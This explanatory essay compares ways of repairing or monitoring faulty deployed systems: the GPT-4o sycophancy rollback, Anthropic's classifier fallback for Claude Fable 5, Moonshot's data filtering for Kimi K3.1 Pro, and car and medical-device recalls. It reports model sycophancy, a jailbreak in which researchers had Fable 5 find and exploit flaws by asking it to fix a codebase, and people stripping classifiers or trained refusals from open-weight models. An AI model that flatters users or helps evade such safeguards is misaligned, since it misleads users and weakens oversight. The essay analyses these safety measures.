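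Restoring the old version worked without a settled diagnosis because the fault had arrived with the update and OpenAI still had the earlier model, which hundreds of millions of people had already used. The rollback also removed the update's improvements, such as better use of memory and fresher data. The old version was not free of sycophancy either. OpenAI called the old version's responses "more balanced", and its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April. In its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine both its training and its system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

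The longer-term changes were mostly to testing. OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It had previously used measurements of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and seldom delayed a launch over them. OpenAI also planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some models before release, and said it would give more weight to its own testers' impressions.

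### Fable 5 and its weaker substitute

Some faults are abilities that only certain people should have. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, belongs to a class of models that are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Defenders need this skill to secure their systems, but criminals also want it to break in.

Anthropic left the hacking ability in Claude Fable 5 and relied on classifiers that route requests that appear to concern cyberattacks to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. This is a strong reason to prefer a monitor here, because if Anthropic had trained the ability out of the model, the defenders would have lost it too, unless the company maintained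 two versions.

Although Anthropic had set the classifiers cautiously, they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would disable the safeguards for almost any request, and found none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to investigate attacks the classifiers missed, including ones spread over many requests.

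The monitor failed publicly within days. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards with prompts that led Fable 5 to point out security flaws in software and, once, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide.

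Anthropic thought the order was unjustified. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic adds that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass, and that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow weakness of this kind. It argues that if one such weakness justified a recall, companies could hardly release new models at all. The government's case is harder to assess because its letter gave no details of its concern.

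Anthropic then repaired the monitor by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days, under what Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls a "fragile truce". Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which shows that a learned monitor can regress just as the component it guards can.

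The fallback is still in use with Fable 5.2, the current version. Anthropic sends flagged requests about cybersecurity to Opus 4.8, and flagged requests about biology or the development of language models to the newer Opus 5. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document that comes with a harmless question can trigger a switch. Anthropic warns users to expect frequent switches even on routine security work. When a classifier blocks a request before any output, Anthropic charges for it only in the categories where false alarms are rarest, which do not include cybersecurity.

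### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of open weights

The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking ability itself. It had reason to, because the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI had tested an earlier model, Kimi K3, and found that its safeguards did not block offensive work. According to The Decoder, the model helped develop exploits and carry out cyber operations without objecting.

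Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. This intervenes earlier than a repair to a finished model, but it also aims to produce weights that lack the unwanted behaviour. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. But its predecessor had scored only 33%, so the filtered model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

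The small effect is not very surprising. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it behaves and notice what its author overlooked. Debugging takes the same skills, which Moonshot had good reason to keep, so its method leaves most of the ability in place for everyone. The overlap is also a problem for Anthropic's classifiers, which deny some honest users legitimate help because a request to fix a program's flaws can also be the start of an attack.

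Moonshot could not simply have copied Anthropic's design, because Moonshot publishes its models' weights. Anthropic's classifiers work because every request to Fable 5 passes through computers that Anthropic controls. Anyone who downloads Kimi's weights can run them on their own machines, without sending requests to Moonshot. Forkast notes that Kimi K3 can run on computers with no internet connection, beyond any central monitoring.

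A developer could publish a classifier along with the weights and ask people to use it. That would help a company that wants a safe product, but an attacker would leave the classifier out, which takes no skill because the model runs well without it. Refusals trained into the weights are a little harder to remove, but people have learned to do it, and some distribute altered copies of popular models that refuse almost nothing.

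The developer also loses most of the other tools that Anthropic used in June. It has no record of the traffic to search for new attacks, and it can't require everyone to install a better classifier once an attack is known. Withdrawing the model or restoring an earlier version would affect only the developer's own servers, because copies elsewhere would keep working. A licence gives some legal control. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence requires certain companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. However, the licence also permits anyone to modify the model, and criminals are unlikely to comply with its terms.

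Moonshot and other companies that host the model can still monitor their own services, but a user whose request is blocked can try another service or download the weights. Protection against determined people therefore has to be in the weights before release and survive further training. Filtering the training data has an advantage here, because in the experiments with medical text, restoring an ability took much more training when developers had left it out from the start than when they had tried to make the model unlearn it afterwards. But material about cyberattacks is easy to find, so a capable attacker could teach the model much of what Moonshot left out.

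### Two recalls of driving software

American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards and don't need a regulator's approval before selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can press for a recall if it later finds a defect. A recall for a software fault is usually an over-the-air update. One recent recall used a repair, and another used a monitor.

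In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driverless taxi going around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. Waymo changed its driving software in November, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Meanwhile, the school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo had told the district about a change to its software. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, began its own inquiry in January 2026.

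So the first repair did not fully work, even though the fault seems easy to describe. A stopped school bus has flashing lights and an extended stop sign, but a car may approach it from any direction, in traffic, and with part of the bus hidden. The district could detect the remaining failures because its cameras did not depend on Waymo's sensors or on Waymo's judgement of what had happened, but most faults in driving software leave no independent record of this kind.

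In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars over Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. The driver has to supervise it at all times. In its recall report to NHTSA, Tesla identified the defect as controls that might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing the feature. The remedy therefore left the steering unchanged but made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver turns on Autosteer or uses it away from major highways, and suspended drivers from using it if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

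This monitor checks the driver, who is the fallback when Autosteer goes wrong. That fallback works only if the driver is watching the road. NHTSA's investigation, closed in April 2024, found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In many of the crashes it examined, an attentive driver would have had time to respond.

NHTSA closed that investigation and immediately opened another into whether the remedy was adequate. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and the agency soon counted 20 such crashes. Its first tests of updated cars had also raised concerns. Tesla had told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it, so the drivers who most needed monitoring could go without that part.

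These crashes do not show whether the update helped, because NHTSA did not report how many would have happened without it. Any count is also incomplete. The agency found that Tesla learned mainly of crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed, and only about 18% of police-reported crashes involve airbag deployment. Waymo's repair was easier to test, because observers can see whether a car stops for the bus but cannot directly see how attentive two million drivers have become.

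Waymo did not have Tesla's option because its taxis carry no driver. Tesla's checks also could not have stopped a car from passing a school bus if an attentive driver trusted the car to stop and reacted too late.

### Rules that require approval for changes

Medical regulators approve products before sale, which slows repair. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally expects a new submission if the maker of an AI-based medical device changes it in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A learned component might need such a change every few months, as hospitals buy new scanners or treat different patients.

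Congress therefore allowed the FDA, in a law of December 2022, to approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes that the maker intends to make;
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the way updates reach users;
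- an assessment of the benefits and risks of those changes.

When the FDA approves a plan for future changes to a program, it in effect approves a repair procedure together with its regression tests. For example, the plan for a program that flags possible bleeding on brain scans might allow the maker to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that it still catches at least 92% of bleeds on a fixed set of test scans and gets no worse for any age group. If the retrained version meets these conditions, the maker can release it without another submission, but the plan does not cover a version that fails.

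This helps most with faults that someone foresaw. If the program turns out to miss bleeds in patients with a particular implant, and the plan does not mention implants, the maker may have to go back to the FDA. Until then, it can warn hospitals or tell them not to rely on the program for those patients, a block that people have to apply by hand.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices. A provider has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not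 count as substantial modifications.

The Act's definition of a substantial modification does not distinguish between repairing a component and adding a monitor to it. A new filter could qualify if it changed how well the system met the requirements, and a small correction to the weights might not. The Act also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, so a provider can include a monitor in the original assessment.

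After the sale, providers must carry out "post-market monitoring", which means collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform for as long as the systems remain in use. They must also report serious incidents and correct, disable or withdraw a system that no longer complies. Unlike a runtime monitor, post-market monitoring does not have to intervene in any particular output. But it could expose a fault that a runtime monitor is masking, if the data include the monitor's interventions.

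The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

ASTM International's standard F3269 describes how to bound the behaviour of an aircraft function too complex to verify fully. Its 2021 edition follows the same principle as the Simplex architecture, with a monitor, a switch and a simpler recovery function. NASA and Boeing based the design of their taxiing system on this standard. Because methods for verifying neural networks are immature and often give only weak guarantees, He and colleagues chose this approach. One of the failures they studied was an insect or dirt on the camera lens, which retraining cannot remove.

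An aviation authority still has to accept the evidence for a particular aircraft, because the standard does not itself grant approval. He and colleagues left making their own design suitable for certification to future work. But the approach shifts the strictest evidence requirements to the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, so engineers should be able to retrain the neural network without producing all of that evidence again.

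How much engineers can reuse after changing the network depends on the kind of monitor. If the monitor enforces a physical limit, and they have proved that the recovery function can always bring the aircraft back from that limit, the proof holds whatever the network outputs. If the monitor is a detector that caught 95% of the old network's errors in tests, they have to measure its coverage again on the new one.
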